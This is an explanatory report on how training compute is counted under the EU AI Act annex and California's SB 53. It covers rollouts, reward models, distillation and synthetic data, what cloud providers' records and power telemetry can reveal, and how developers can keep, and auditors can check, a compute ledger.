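The institute had several outside models answer a set of prompts, along with the reference model, which was the version of Tülu at the start of this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o or a similar model graded the answers, and the institute paired useful ones with less useful ones. The reference model then calculated how likely it would have been to write each answer. During training, the new model made the same calculation, and the algorithm compared the two results to update the weights.

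The table applies both tests to this work, assuming that the developer keeps the data private.

| Work | Erben and colleagues' test | Commission's annex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the outside models and the grader | excluded | probably excluded |
| Writing the answers | excluded | included |
| Grading the answers | excluded | probably included |
| Calculating the reference model's probabilities | included | included |
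| Training on the pairs | included | included |

Erben and colleagues exclude the answers and grades because other developers could reuse them, even though the reference model generated some of the answers. The Commission, however, counts the forward passes that produced them. Both tests count the reference model's probabilities because they are of no use for training a different model.

The disagreement would have made no practical difference to Tülu. Erben and colleagues estimate that the last two rows account for about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. Even if writing and grading the answers took a hundred times as much compute as those two rows, it would add only about 0.1% to the total. The institute also publishes its training data, so the Commission's exception would probably cover the answers and grades.

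For a developer with larger private datasets, the choice of test could decide whether the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose weight updates take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating private, reusable synthetic data takes 3 × 10²⁴. The total is 9 × 10²⁴ under the test from Erben and colleagues and 1.2 × 10²⁵ under the annex. The developer should use the annex figure, since the Erben test has no legal force.

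### Reward models and value functions

When no program can check an answer, such as a piece of advice or a poem, developers often train a reward model on examples of preferred answers and use it to score each rollout. Some methods also use a value function, which predicts the final score of an unfinished answer.

The Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models covers only their training. The passes that produce their scores probably count, because those scores directly shape the main model's weight updates. Running a reward model with 70 billion weights over a trillion tokens of rollouts takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Automatic checks take much less compute. In the preliminary stage for the Cantonese models, calculating the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps.

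Here the test from Erben and colleagues can be broader than the annex. They would count the training of an auxiliary model if it and the main model develop together and depend on each other. A value function arguably fits, because developers usually keep training it as the main model changes. If it has as many weights as the main model and trains on the same tokens, counting it would double the compute for weight updates in this stage. But the Commission explicitly excludes value functions, so the developer can leave that training out.

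Under the annex, the exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". This phrase makes more sense as a rule against counting the same training twice than it does when read literally. A literal reading would allow a developer to have a model grade its own answers, call it an auxiliary model and exclude all its training. That would contradict the annex's requirement to include any compute that directly updates the model's weights.

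### Distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a teacher model, which is often larger. That output may be answers the teacher generates, or the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token at each point in the training text, which contain more information than the text alone.

The Commission's annex excludes the compute used to train the teacher (the "parent model" in the annex). As with reward models, it doesn't exclude the compute used to run the teacher. If the student trains on private answers, the annex expressly includes the forward passes that produced them. The teacher's probabilities also contribute to the student's capabilities, so the compute used to calculate them should count too.

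The choice of method can therefore change the total considerably. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion weights took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The student has 50 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher generates 2 trillion of those tokens, that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 5 × 10²⁴. If the teacher instead calculates probabilities for all 10 trillion, that adds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU threshold even without counting the teacher's own training.

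Some methods use one model as both teacher and student. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake during training, Cursor inserted a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. The hint improved the model's probabilities for its next words, and Cursor then trained the model to give similar probabilities without it. The compute for the extra forward passes with the hint should be added to the model's total, which already includes the training of the shared weights.

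#### The conflict with the lifecycle rule

Excluding the teacher's training is hard to reconcile with the Commission's broad notion of a model, which it adopted partly in response to distillation. Under that notion, the student in the example could count as the same model as its teacher, whose training compute is already well above 10²⁵, and the student's own total of 5 × 10²⁴ would then make no difference.

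The developer could reply that the student began with random weights and had its own foundational run on 10 trillion tokens. That would start a new lifecycle, and the annex would exclude the teacher's training from the student's total. This argument is fairly strong for a student that had a full pre-training run. It is weaker if the developer only distils a specialised skill into a model from the same family, and it fails if the student started with some of the teacher's weights, because the compute used to train those weights counts towards the student's total.

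The law firm DLA Piper takes the stricter view that developers of distilled or quantised versions must take into account the FLOP used to create the original model. This is plainly right for quantised versions, since their weights come from the original. For distillation, the firm doesn't address the annex's exclusion, which is nearly the opposite of its view. Its conclusion could still be correct when a developer distils its own model, because of the lifecycle rule, but it seems wrong when a company distils somebody else's model into new weights.

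A cautious developer would calculate the student's total under the annex and then check whether the student belongs to a model that already has systemic risk. If that is unclear, the developer could include the student in the teacher's continuing risk assessment, which would probably be less work than defending the narrow reading later.

Casper and colleagues criticize the exclusion of teacher models as the "distillation loophole", because a student model can gain much of its ability from training that isn't counted in its total. They report that the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, so the Commission seems to have changed its mind. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, which V3 partly learned from.

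Including the teacher's training would create other problems. If a company made 20 small students from one teacher, each student would have a larger total than the teacher, even if that student could only sort emails. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably calculate how much a helper model's training compute improves the model that learns from it. A separate rule for students that approach their teachers' performance would address the loophole more precisely, but it would require capability tests as well as a compute count.

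### Can developers trace synthetic data?

Before the Commission finished its guidelines, companies objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data in the final mixture, that a training run seldom uses an entire synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute for the part it does use is technically infeasible.

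The Commission's rule avoids some of this difficulty by counting the compute used to generate the whole pool of data, so a developer that selects from the pool doesn't need to know how much compute went into the selected part. It needs the total for the generation jobs and a record of which datasets they produced. The final guidelines also require this only for the 10²⁵ threshold, so it shouldn't burden most small developers.

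Morrison and colleagues measured each stage of Olmo 3's complicated development process and argue that this disproves claims that such reporting is impractical. Their work only partly answers those claims, because it gives a single total for generating data for the whole model family. The total shows that a developer can record generation separately, but it doesn't show that the developer can trace each document in the final mixture to the job that wrote it.

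The objection is strongest for old or purchased data. A company may have mixed text from several generators over three years, deleted the logs and sampled a small part of the result. If it bought answers from another company's model, it may not know how many weights that model has. Casper and colleagues recommend estimating from the available context and the market price of compute in such cases. For example, a developer could multiply the number of purchased tokens by a plausible range for the generator's size. If the highest estimate is below the threshold, more precise records wouldn't change the model's status.

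For new data, the developer can largely avoid the problem by giving each dataset an identifier when generating it and keeping that identifier through filtering and mixing. The Indian-language project shows why the accounting has to begin early. Its total covers the training of the released lineage but excludes the inference used for translation. If the project trained its model on those translations and kept them private, an EU total would have to include the computation used to translate them, and someone would need to find the records of it.

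### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether this includes the rollouts or only the weight updates. Including the rollouts is the more convincing reading, because the weight updates depend on them. The statute also refers to computing "for" activities such as reinforcement learning, which naturally includes producing the material those activities use.

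Counting rollouts could decide whether SB 53 applies. Suppose pre-training takes 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations, reinforcement-learning updates take 3 × 10²⁴ and rollouts take 6 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁶ with the rollouts, just above California's threshold, and 9.5 × 10²⁵ without them. The developer would have difficulty explaining why its reinforcement learning didn't include generating the answers. It would also need to separate the rollouts from answers to customers, and the two can look much the same in a cloud provider's records.

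Running a reward model during reinforcement learning probably counts for the same reason rollouts do. It is less clear whether training the reward model counts. The process requires that training, but the training produces a separate model, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models. A developer could reasonably leave this training out if it records the omission and checks whether including it would change the result.

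The statute doesn't mention distillation. The student's own training counts, and if a teacher supplies probabilities during reinforcement learning, running the teacher is arguably part of that stage. Text that the teacher generated beforehand raises the same question as other synthetic data. The teacher's training seems too remote to count when the student starts from random weights, since the developer hasn't modified the teacher. A Californian developer could therefore train a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, use it only internally, and release a capable student trained with a total of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The teacher would make the company a frontier developer, but the student probably wouldn't be a frontier model, so its release wouldn't require a transparency report.

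## What a cloud provider's records can separate

A cloud provider knows how much hardware a developer rented and for how long. With some extra measurement, it can often tell whether a large job was training a model or running one. It rarely knows which model the job belonged to, because that depends on the weights the job started from and on what the developer later did with the output.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers could tell a regulator, partly by interviewing them. Providers already kept billing data, such as machine types and hours, and monitored power and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly. Some also measured how busy each accelerator was. Providers generally couldn't inspect customers' code, training data or settings, because they had designed their services to keep these private. Billing records have since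 become more detailed about hardware, but not about models.

### What the provider sees

#### Reserved machines

A customer that reserves machines usually runs its own software on them, so the provider's main record is the bill. The billing export from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has up to 125 columns, according to AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0*. They cover the account, product, price, any reservation and any tags, which are labels the customer attaches to resources, such as project names.

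The export can have a row for every machine and hour if the customer switches on that level of detail, but none of its column groups covers models or purposes. AWS's *Line item details* explains that an ordinary rented machine appears as "RunInstances" in the column for the type of operation. It would get that value whether it was training a model, testing one or waiting for work.

Large developers often reserve capacity in advance and pay for it even when it is idle. In November 2025, AWS introduced labels that separate used from unused reserved capacity, hour by hour (AWS, 2025). FOCUS, a billing format shared by cloud companies, makes the same distinction in *Capacity Reservation Status*. A developer can therefore leave out the hours in which it never started the machines. However, "used" probably means only that a machine was running, even if the training job on it had crashed.

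The provider can also collect telemetry, meaning measurements such as power draw and network traffic, some of which it can take from outside the machine. Reading the accelerators' own counters is harder when the customer controls the operating system.

#### Managed clusters

In a managed cluster, the provider also supplies the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The scheduler records each job's user, size, start time and end time, and usually a job name that the customer chose.

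A cloud bill may not show which user, team or project used the computing power. Charges for HyperPod, AWS's managed service for training clusters, identify only the type of machine, according to AWS Labs' *GPU Cost Allocation from CUR*. To divide the cost by user, team or project, the customer has to multiply the GPU-hours in the scheduler's records by an hourly rate.

AWS also offers usage reports for these clusters. In an example from AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod*, 20 teams share a cluster and Team A uses 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its own quota and 30 from capacity it borrowed. A more detailed report lists individual tasks with their times and machine types, and shows which ones the scheduler interrupted. These reports are enough to charge Team A for its share, but if Team A does reinforcement learning for three models, somebody still has to match each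 task to a model.

Scheduler records and the bill both measure allocation, but their totals can differ. HPE's *Historical Cluster Usage Data* describes cluster software that leaves out time when a GPU is starting up or has no job, so the software's total may be lower than the cloud provider's. If the bill shows 1 million GPU-hours and the scheduler shows 880,000, the other 120,000 may be startup or idle time, and the developer shouldn't assign them to a model without checking.

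#### Managed training and model services

In a managed fine-tuning service, the customer chooses a base model and uploads examples, and the provider runs the job that produces the modified model. To run it, the provider needs to know which weights to load, how many tokens to process and where to save the result. Records of these details come closest to what the counting rules require, because they connect the computation to a particular starting checkpoint and output. They don't cover work outside the service, such as generating the examples on rented machines.

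Services that sell access to finished models measure usage in tokens. The FinOps Foundation's *How to Build a Generative AI Cost and Usage Tracker*, a guide for corporate customers, includes a sample database that records each request's model, access key, time, and number of tokens in and out. A developer that knew the model's size could estimate the computation from the token counts, but the database has no field for what the customer did with the answers. The foundation also advises against keeping the text of prompts and answers for long because it may be sensitive, although that text might be the only evidence of what the answers were for.

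### Six distinctions

The counting rules treat some kinds of work differently even though those kinds look similar on the hardware. The table gives a rough judgement of what a provider could tell from each kind of record, assuming job names are accurate and nobody is hiding anything.

| Distinction | Reserved machines | Managed cluster | Managed service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training or inference | often, with telemetry | often | yes |
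| Final run or ablation | only from size | from size and job names | rarely |
| Rollouts or answers to customers | sometimes, from network traffic | from job names and traffic | if the service runs the reinforcement learning |
| Synthetic data or other generated text | no | only from job names | rarely |
| Developer's own model or another firm's | no | only from job names | if the provider supplied the base model |
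| Restart or new run | sometimes | often | usually |

### Training or inference

Training follows a recognisable cycle. The accelerators calculate together at high power, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. Each step ends by updating the weights, which inference doesn't do.

Training and inference also differ at larger scales. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load over hours, while inference varies unpredictably. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare because the machines peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

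Earlier research on classifying workloads had reached 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate on commercial clusters. In the earlier studies, researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high for reports to a regulator.

Several tests in 2026 did better. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard GPU counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and built a classifier to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time, though less often when the researchers disguised the training. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples without training. If that rate held for whole jobs, a provider that checked 10,000 inference jobs would have about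 300 false alarms to investigate.

This method needs counters that the provider can trust. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host machine's operating system, but on reserved machines the customer often does. An external sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 samples of five seconds each. They ran 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because it depends mainly on memory speed and leaves a distinctive pattern in the current.

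A provider could also ask customers to declare their work and then look for anything that doesn't match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one GPU by recording the GPU's supply current during inference and idle time, then flagging any later sample that looked different. The check caught at least 99.9% of the training samples and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

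The result depended on a complete and honest reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level, the check missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. The test model had 168 million weights, over 2,000 times fewer than the largest Llama 3.1 model.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. What the meter detects is a repeating schedule, so other work with a similar cycle can also set it off. Power is a weaker guide to the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies with the number format and the data, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

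None of these tests was run on a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1, and the data-centre test had no real measurements. Larger jobs may be easier to recognise, though. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training that ran on several GPUs, partly because the GPUs had to communicate with each other.

A provider may not need a classifier to recognise a large pre-training run, because few other workloads would look like one. Heim and colleagues suggested looking for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network that are steadily busy and have little outside traffic.

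For attributing compute to a model, a workload classifier's categories are a bigger problem than its accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp put several kinds of fine-tuning under "training". Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated fine-tuning separately, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second, but this overlaps with their range of 0.5 to 1.5 for other training. A classifier would probably label rollouts as inference, although the EU's count of training compute almost certainly includes them. A provider could therefore classify every job correctly, add up the "training" jobs and still get the wrong total for a model.

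### A final run or an ablation

Final runs and ablations both update weights, so the main way to tell them apart is by size. A job that occupies 10,000 accelerators for two months is very unlikely to be an ablation.

Smaller jobs are ambiguous. A customer that runs 512 H100s for two weeks at 40% utilisation uses about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This could be the whole pre-training run for a small firm's main model, enough to exceed the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold, or one of dozens of experiments at a large developer.

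Heim and colleagues thought that scale would help distinguish design work from training. It does for the largest runs, which were their main concern, but not for a job like this one.

Job names may help identify experiments, if researchers use names such as "data-mix-ablation-17". But a name reflects what the researcher planned at the start. If the experiment goes well and the developer continues training from its checkpoint, the experiment's computation becomes part of the new model's total, though the scheduler's record of the original job stays the same.

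### Rollouts or answers to customers

A model generates text both during reinforcement learning and when serving customers, often with the same software. Network traffic is probably the best way to tell the two apart. During reinforcement learning, the machines that generate rollouts need fresh copies of the weights as training proceeds. One copy of a model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, so the provider might see large transfers between two groups of machines throughout the run. Machines that serve customers receive new weights much less often and exchange small messages with the internet all day.

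Outside traffic does not always come from serving customers, because a model that learns to browse the web during reinforcement learning also produces it. A developer may also serve customers during the day and generate rollouts on the same machines at night, in which case the bill shows one continuous reservation. None of the 2026 experiments tried to separate rollouts from answers to customers, so it is unclear how well these clues would work in practice.

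Sometimes the same answer belongs in both categories, because the developer sends it to a customer and later trains on it. The provider cannot tell from measurements taken while the model is answering whether the developer will train on that conversation months later.

### Synthetic data or other generated text

The hardware does the same work whether a company is generating a billion product descriptions for a shopping site or a billion training exercises for its next model. Reading the text might not show its purpose either, since product descriptions can also be training data.

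Developers can store synthetic data, which makes this harder because the compute used to generate it in January might become part of a model's total in November.

Storage records could be more useful than power measurements. If a generation job and a training job both use the provider's storage, and the customer has switched on access logs, the logs could show the training job reading files that the generation job wrote. This connection is easy to lose if the developer filters the files, mixes them with others or copies them to another cloud. The logs may also not show whether the data was publicly accessible at the time of training, which affects whether the EU count includes the compute used to generate it.

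### The developer's own model or another firm's

On reserved machines, continued training of a developer's own model looks much like fine-tuning a downloaded model of the same size. The provider might notice an incoming transfer of 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, but that could be another firm's open model or the developer's own checkpoint from a different cloud.

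A managed service has better information about the base model when the customer picks it from the service's catalogue. If the customer uploads weights instead, the provider has the file but may not know where it came from. It could compare the file with published models, but that would mean inspecting customer data.

The name on the account isn't enough to identify whose model it is. If a contractor rents the machines to train another company's model, only the contractor's name appears on the bill.

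### A restart or a new run

Scheduler records often make a restart fairly obvious. For example, a job on 2,048 accelerators stops at noon, and another with the same name and size begins twenty minutes later. On reserved machines, however, the provider may see only that the load fell and then returned.

The count depends on what the second job loaded. If it continued from the latest checkpoint, nearly all the earlier computation belongs to the same model. If it started from random weights, the earlier job may be an abandoned run and probably doesn't count. Loading a checkpoint from 50,000 steps earlier falls somewhere in between. The scheduler record could look the same in all three cases.

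Telemetry can help show whether two jobs trained the same model. If the second job read several hundred gigabytes from storage before it started calculating, it probably loaded a checkpoint. But continued pretraining also starts by loading a checkpoint, sometimes with another firm's weights. To settle the question, the provider would need to know which file the job read and which earlier job had saved it. The file's name is normally in the developer's own settings but not in a billing export.

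### Labels, missing records and several clouds

Tags and job names could resolve many of these cases, but the customer writes them. The FinOps Foundation warns that companies may be unable to enforce tags on every request to a model, and that teams may misattribute their usage, deliberately or by mistake. It recommends a separate account for each workload if a company can't agree on a common system.

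A developer could likewise open one training account per model. In the earlier example, this would separate the fine-tuning of Chat from the continued pretraining of Code. It wouldn't solve the problem of Base's pretraining, which belongs in both models' totals but can appear in only one account.

Companies also label their work in different ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many large companies had built their own systems for tracking compute by project, but that no generally accepted standard existed. FOCUS has made cloud bills easier to compare, but it covers only billing.

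Detailed records may also disappear before anyone needs them. HyperPod's usage reports cover up to 180 days, according to AWS's *Observability for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod cluster orchestrated by Amazon EKS*. According to AWS's *Generate reports*, the customer has to set up the reporting system first and can choose how long to keep the data. Suppose pre-training ends in February, reinforcement learning ends in October, and the developer tries to add up the model's total compute in November. By then the task reports for pre-training may be gone, and the February bill can't replace them because it doesn't list jobs.

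Company reorganisations can also leave gaps in the records. When an AWS account moves to a new organisation, its new exports cover only the period after the move. The old exports are available only to people who still have access to the storage where the company kept them.

A developer may also train one model on several clouds. If it uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training with one provider and 5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning with another, each provider sees less than the 10²⁵ threshold, while the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Two providers are enough for a model just above the threshold, though Heim and colleagues thought that developers would struggle to evade a threshold this way because a model far above it would need more than ten. A developer may also have ordinary reasons to split the work, such as price or the availability of chips.

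Providers could combine their records, but that might expose commercial secrets and raise competition-law problems. When computing power is resold, the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller and not the developer.

### Confidentiality and legal authority

Heim and colleagues report that providers don't access customer data without permission unless they need to maintain the cluster or the law compels them. So a provider usually has no right to open a customer's checkpoint, even if doing so would let it identify the model.

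Confidential computing might let a customer prove that a job loaded a particular checkpoint without revealing the weights. It uses protected areas of a chip to keep code and data private, even from the cloud provider, and can also produce evidence of what ran there. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought such checks still needed technical development.

Erben and colleagues considered using cloud records to check the compute that developers declare to the EU. The provider would tell the regulator what type of work the customer ran and how large it was. They thought this was technically feasible, because providers already collect much of the data, but wrote that legal authority to access it "remains unclear" under the AI Act. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments, especially the United States. Providers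 might also resist to protect their clients' confidentiality. Their records would be less valuable as an independent check if the provider and the developer were closely connected or part of the same company.

Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary approach, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records and submit them as evidence. This seems more practical because the customer's consent removes much of the confidentiality problem. It wouldn't catch a developer that wanted to hide a training run, but it could help an honest one support a compute figure close to a threshold.

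In some cases the records alone would show that a model stayed below the 10²⁵-operation threshold. If all the hardware a developer rented could have performed only 6 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, no model trained from scratch on it can have passed 10²⁵. If the hardware could have performed 5 × 10²⁵, the provider can confirm the dates, machine types and GPU-hours of the jobs on the developer's list, but it usually can't tell whether the list leaves out a job that contributed to the model.

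## Keeping and checking a compute ledger

A developer can keep a compute ledger that records each job's purpose, which model it was for, the FLOP it used, and the checkpoints it read and wrote. An auditor can compare the ledger with the provider's invoices, trace the checkpoints back from the released model, and re-run samples of the training. These checks work well for the training that produced the released weights, but less well for experiments, where how much compute counts toward the model can depend on how someone used the results.

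### What to record for each job

The table shows a possible entry for the continued pretraining of Code, the coding model in the earlier example.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud job identifier | account, cluster and job number |
| Accelerators | 2,048 H100s for about 21 days, 1.04 million GPU-hours |
| FLOP and method | 1.5 × 10²⁴, from 100 billion weights and 2.5 trillion tokens |
| Purpose | continue pretraining Base on software |
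| Input checkpoint | hash of Base's final checkpoint |
| Output checkpoints | hash and time of each saved checkpoint |
| Datasets | read two, one of them generated by job 7731; produced none |
| Fate of the output | released as Code on 3 September; later merged into Duo |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so two checkpoints with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same file. The developer can also give an outsider the hash without revealing the weights.

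A launch script can fill in most of these fields, but a person has to state the purpose. It's best to require this before the job starts, because people may describe an experiment differently once they know how it went.

The developer can't know the fate of the output in advance, so it should add dated updates and keep the old text. If an ablation goes unexpectedly well and the main run continues from its checkpoint, the purpose remains "ablation", but the fate becomes "parent of job 9120", and the ablation's compute counts toward the new model's total.

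For jobs that generate data, the ledger should also show whether and when the data became public, because the EU count excludes publicly accessible synthetic data. For experiments, it should show whether a person or a program used the results, because the Commission's exclusion covers lessons learnt "by humans". The price is also worth recording, because earlier bills in California and New York combined compute thresholds with cost thresholds.

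### Why legal categories should come later

A single yes-or-no column for whether each job counts would be wrong for at least one rule when the job generates private synthetic data. Such a job counts toward the EU's 10²⁵ threshold but not its 10²³ threshold, and whether it counts under SB 53 is unsettled. Separate columns for the three rules could all become outdated.

The developer should describe the activity behind each ledger entry and keep a separate list of which activities each rule includes. When a definition changes, the developer edits the list and adds up the same entries again, without measuring anything again. It should also keep old versions of the list, so that someone in 2028 can reproduce the figure in a 2026 notification.

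Definitions have already changed. For example, the Commission stopped counting the compute used to train teacher models. If it reversed this, a developer that had logged every job could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, but one that had logged only the jobs that counted at the time would have to reconstruct it from old bills.

### Proposals for a common standard

The most complete set of proposals consists of seven principles from Casper and colleagues:

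1. Count all the cost and compute that a developer uses upstream of the final system.
2. Exclude the cost and compute behind existing, openly available resources.
3. Exclude activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised accounting reports.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update thresholds and standards regularly.

The sixth principle addresses a way of gaming the compute count. Generating data by machine costs less than paying people to write it, but it takes a lot of computation, while human writing takes almost none. A developer could therefore stay below a single threshold by using human-written data instead.

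For the fifth, the developer would describe each activity and its purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimates or exemptions. The developer could produce this report from its ledger, but the report couldn't replace the ledger because it needn't include checkpoint hashes and the developer would already have applied the exemptions.

The second principle is difficult to apply to a company that downloads Llama 3.1 and trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The principle counts only the company's own compute, while the Commission's annex also counts Meta's, which brings the modified model's total to about 4 × 10²⁵. Casper and colleagues argue for excluding open resources because their records are often inconsistent and they already give everyone the same capabilities for free. That is a good reason when measuring what a developer has added, but the AI Act's threshold is meant to indicate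 how capable the model is. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may want a separate rule for open models that already exceed a threshold.

The suggested exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months, depends on when development of the new model began. A developer that published a base model in January could claim that everything before August was general research. The ledger would help check this claim by showing when a job first loaded the base model's checkpoint.

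The third principle is hard to apply when safety training is mixed with other training. In a reinforcement-learning run of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, 5% of the prompts might be dangerous requests that the model should refuse. The developer might want to exempt 5% of the compute, but each weight update combines both kinds of prompt, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. A separate refusal-training stage would be easier to exempt, so developers near a threshold would have a reason to train refusals separately, even if mixing the prompts made the model safer.

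CSET compares compute with money. A company can use several banks and still combine its transactions in one set of books, because accounting standards make the records compatible. CSET wants cloud providers to offer usage reports in a standard format, and standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to work with companies that already track compute internally. Standard reports would make it much easier to add up work done on several clouds. They wouldn't show which model the work was for unless the standard also covered checkpoints and datasets, which CSET doesn't mention.

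#### Leaving out the last 20%

Erben and colleagues proposed a 20% exemption for minor techniques, under which the developer would certify that the work it hadn't tracked in detail was below this limit. They chose 20% because estimates based on hardware and estimates based on model size still differed by about that much after averaging. They reasoned that tracking compute more precisely than this would not make the overall estimate meaningfully more accurate.

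An omission always lowers the total, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it, so the two aren't quite comparable. If the tracked work comes to 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and makes up just over 80% of the total, the true figure is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A developer could use the shortcut safely only if its tracked work were at most 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP or above 10²⁵.

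Even without the exemption, the 20% limit could help a developer decide where to focus its effort. A launch script can log the hours of every small job with almost no extra work, and staff can leave the detailed FLOP calculations until the total nears a threshold.

### Matching hours to invoices

The auditor should begin with invoices and scheduler records obtained directly from the cloud provider, with the developer's permission. The auditor can use the job identifiers to match each ledger entry to hours on the bill. If an entry has no match, the job may have run on the developer's own hardware or another cloud, and the auditor will need records from there too.

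The next step is to account for hours that are on the bill but not in the ledger. Suppose the provider charged for 5.2 million H100-hours and the ledger lists 4.9 million. Of the 300,000 missing hours, 180,000 are labeled as unused reservations, which leaves 120,000 unexplained. Even at full speed, the GPUs could have performed only about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. That isn't enough to bring a model from 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the EU threshold, but it could be enough for a model at 9.8 × 10²⁴.

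Missing hours spread thinly over the year are probably startup time and short failures, but if they come from 2,000 accelerators that were busy for 60 hours in one week, somebody probably left a job out of the ledger.

If the totals match, the ledger covers the hours at the providers the auditor knows about. The developer might have used another provider without mentioning it, so the auditor should also check the developer's financial accounts for payments to other cloud companies. Free computing from a partner might not appear there.

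### Following the hashes and checking the times

The auditor then hashes the released weight files on the machines that serve customers. One ledger entry should list that hash as an output. The entry's input hash identifies the previous job, and the auditor follows these links back to the first job. If no entry lists a particular checkpoint as an output, part of the history is missing. If customers are served a quantised copy, its hash won't match that of the full-precision checkpoint, so the auditor has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

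To check the start of a training run, the auditor can regenerate the random initial weights from the recorded seed, the number that determines them. If training began with another firm's open model, the auditor can compare the first checkpoint with the published file.

Matching hashes show that the entries are consistent with each other, but not that the developer wrote them at the time or that the recorded job turned one checkpoint into the next. Depositing the hashes with a third party during training makes it much harder to rewrite the record later. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this after every pass through the training data, with one combined hash for all the checkpoints from that pass.

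They also found that someone could cheat their method by depositing genuine checkpoints from one run and submitting the final model from another. To prevent this, the auditor has to check that each segment of training starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the released model.

An auditor can also check the ledger against the times at which checkpoints were saved. At full speed, 2,048 H100s can perform about 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in an hour, so if the ledger claims 2 × 10²² between two checkpoints saved an hour apart, something is wrong. For a model near a threshold, an unusually long gap is more suspicious. If 1,000 steps normally take 40 minutes but one set took three hours, with no recorded fault, the accelerators may have done training that isn't in the ledger. The auditor should take the times from the provider's storage logs where possible,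 because a developer can change the timestamps on its own files. Even accurate times only show that the job could have produced the checkpoint.

### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor can check a training record by loading a checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps on the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because different chips round and add numbers in slightly different ways. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance large enough to allow for these differences but small enough to reveal a false record.

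*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines this with tests that need less compute. The developer provides a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor looks for sudden jumps in the weights and then tests what the model has memorised. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it hasn't seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data listed for the preceding segment, the developer probably didn't train on that data. Testing 1% of the data this way, together with a check on the data order, takes about 1.3% of the original training compute.

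The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one, the researchers joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, as a developer might do to keep an earlier pre-training run out of its ledger. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later model showed no memorization of the data from the first run.

In another experiment, the researchers secretly added data to one segment. The memorisation test missed this because an auditor can't test for data it doesn't know about. Re-running the segment exposed the addition, even when it was only 5% extra data of a different kind. This result may matter more for a compute threshold, since a developer that wants a lower total would hide training rather than invent it.

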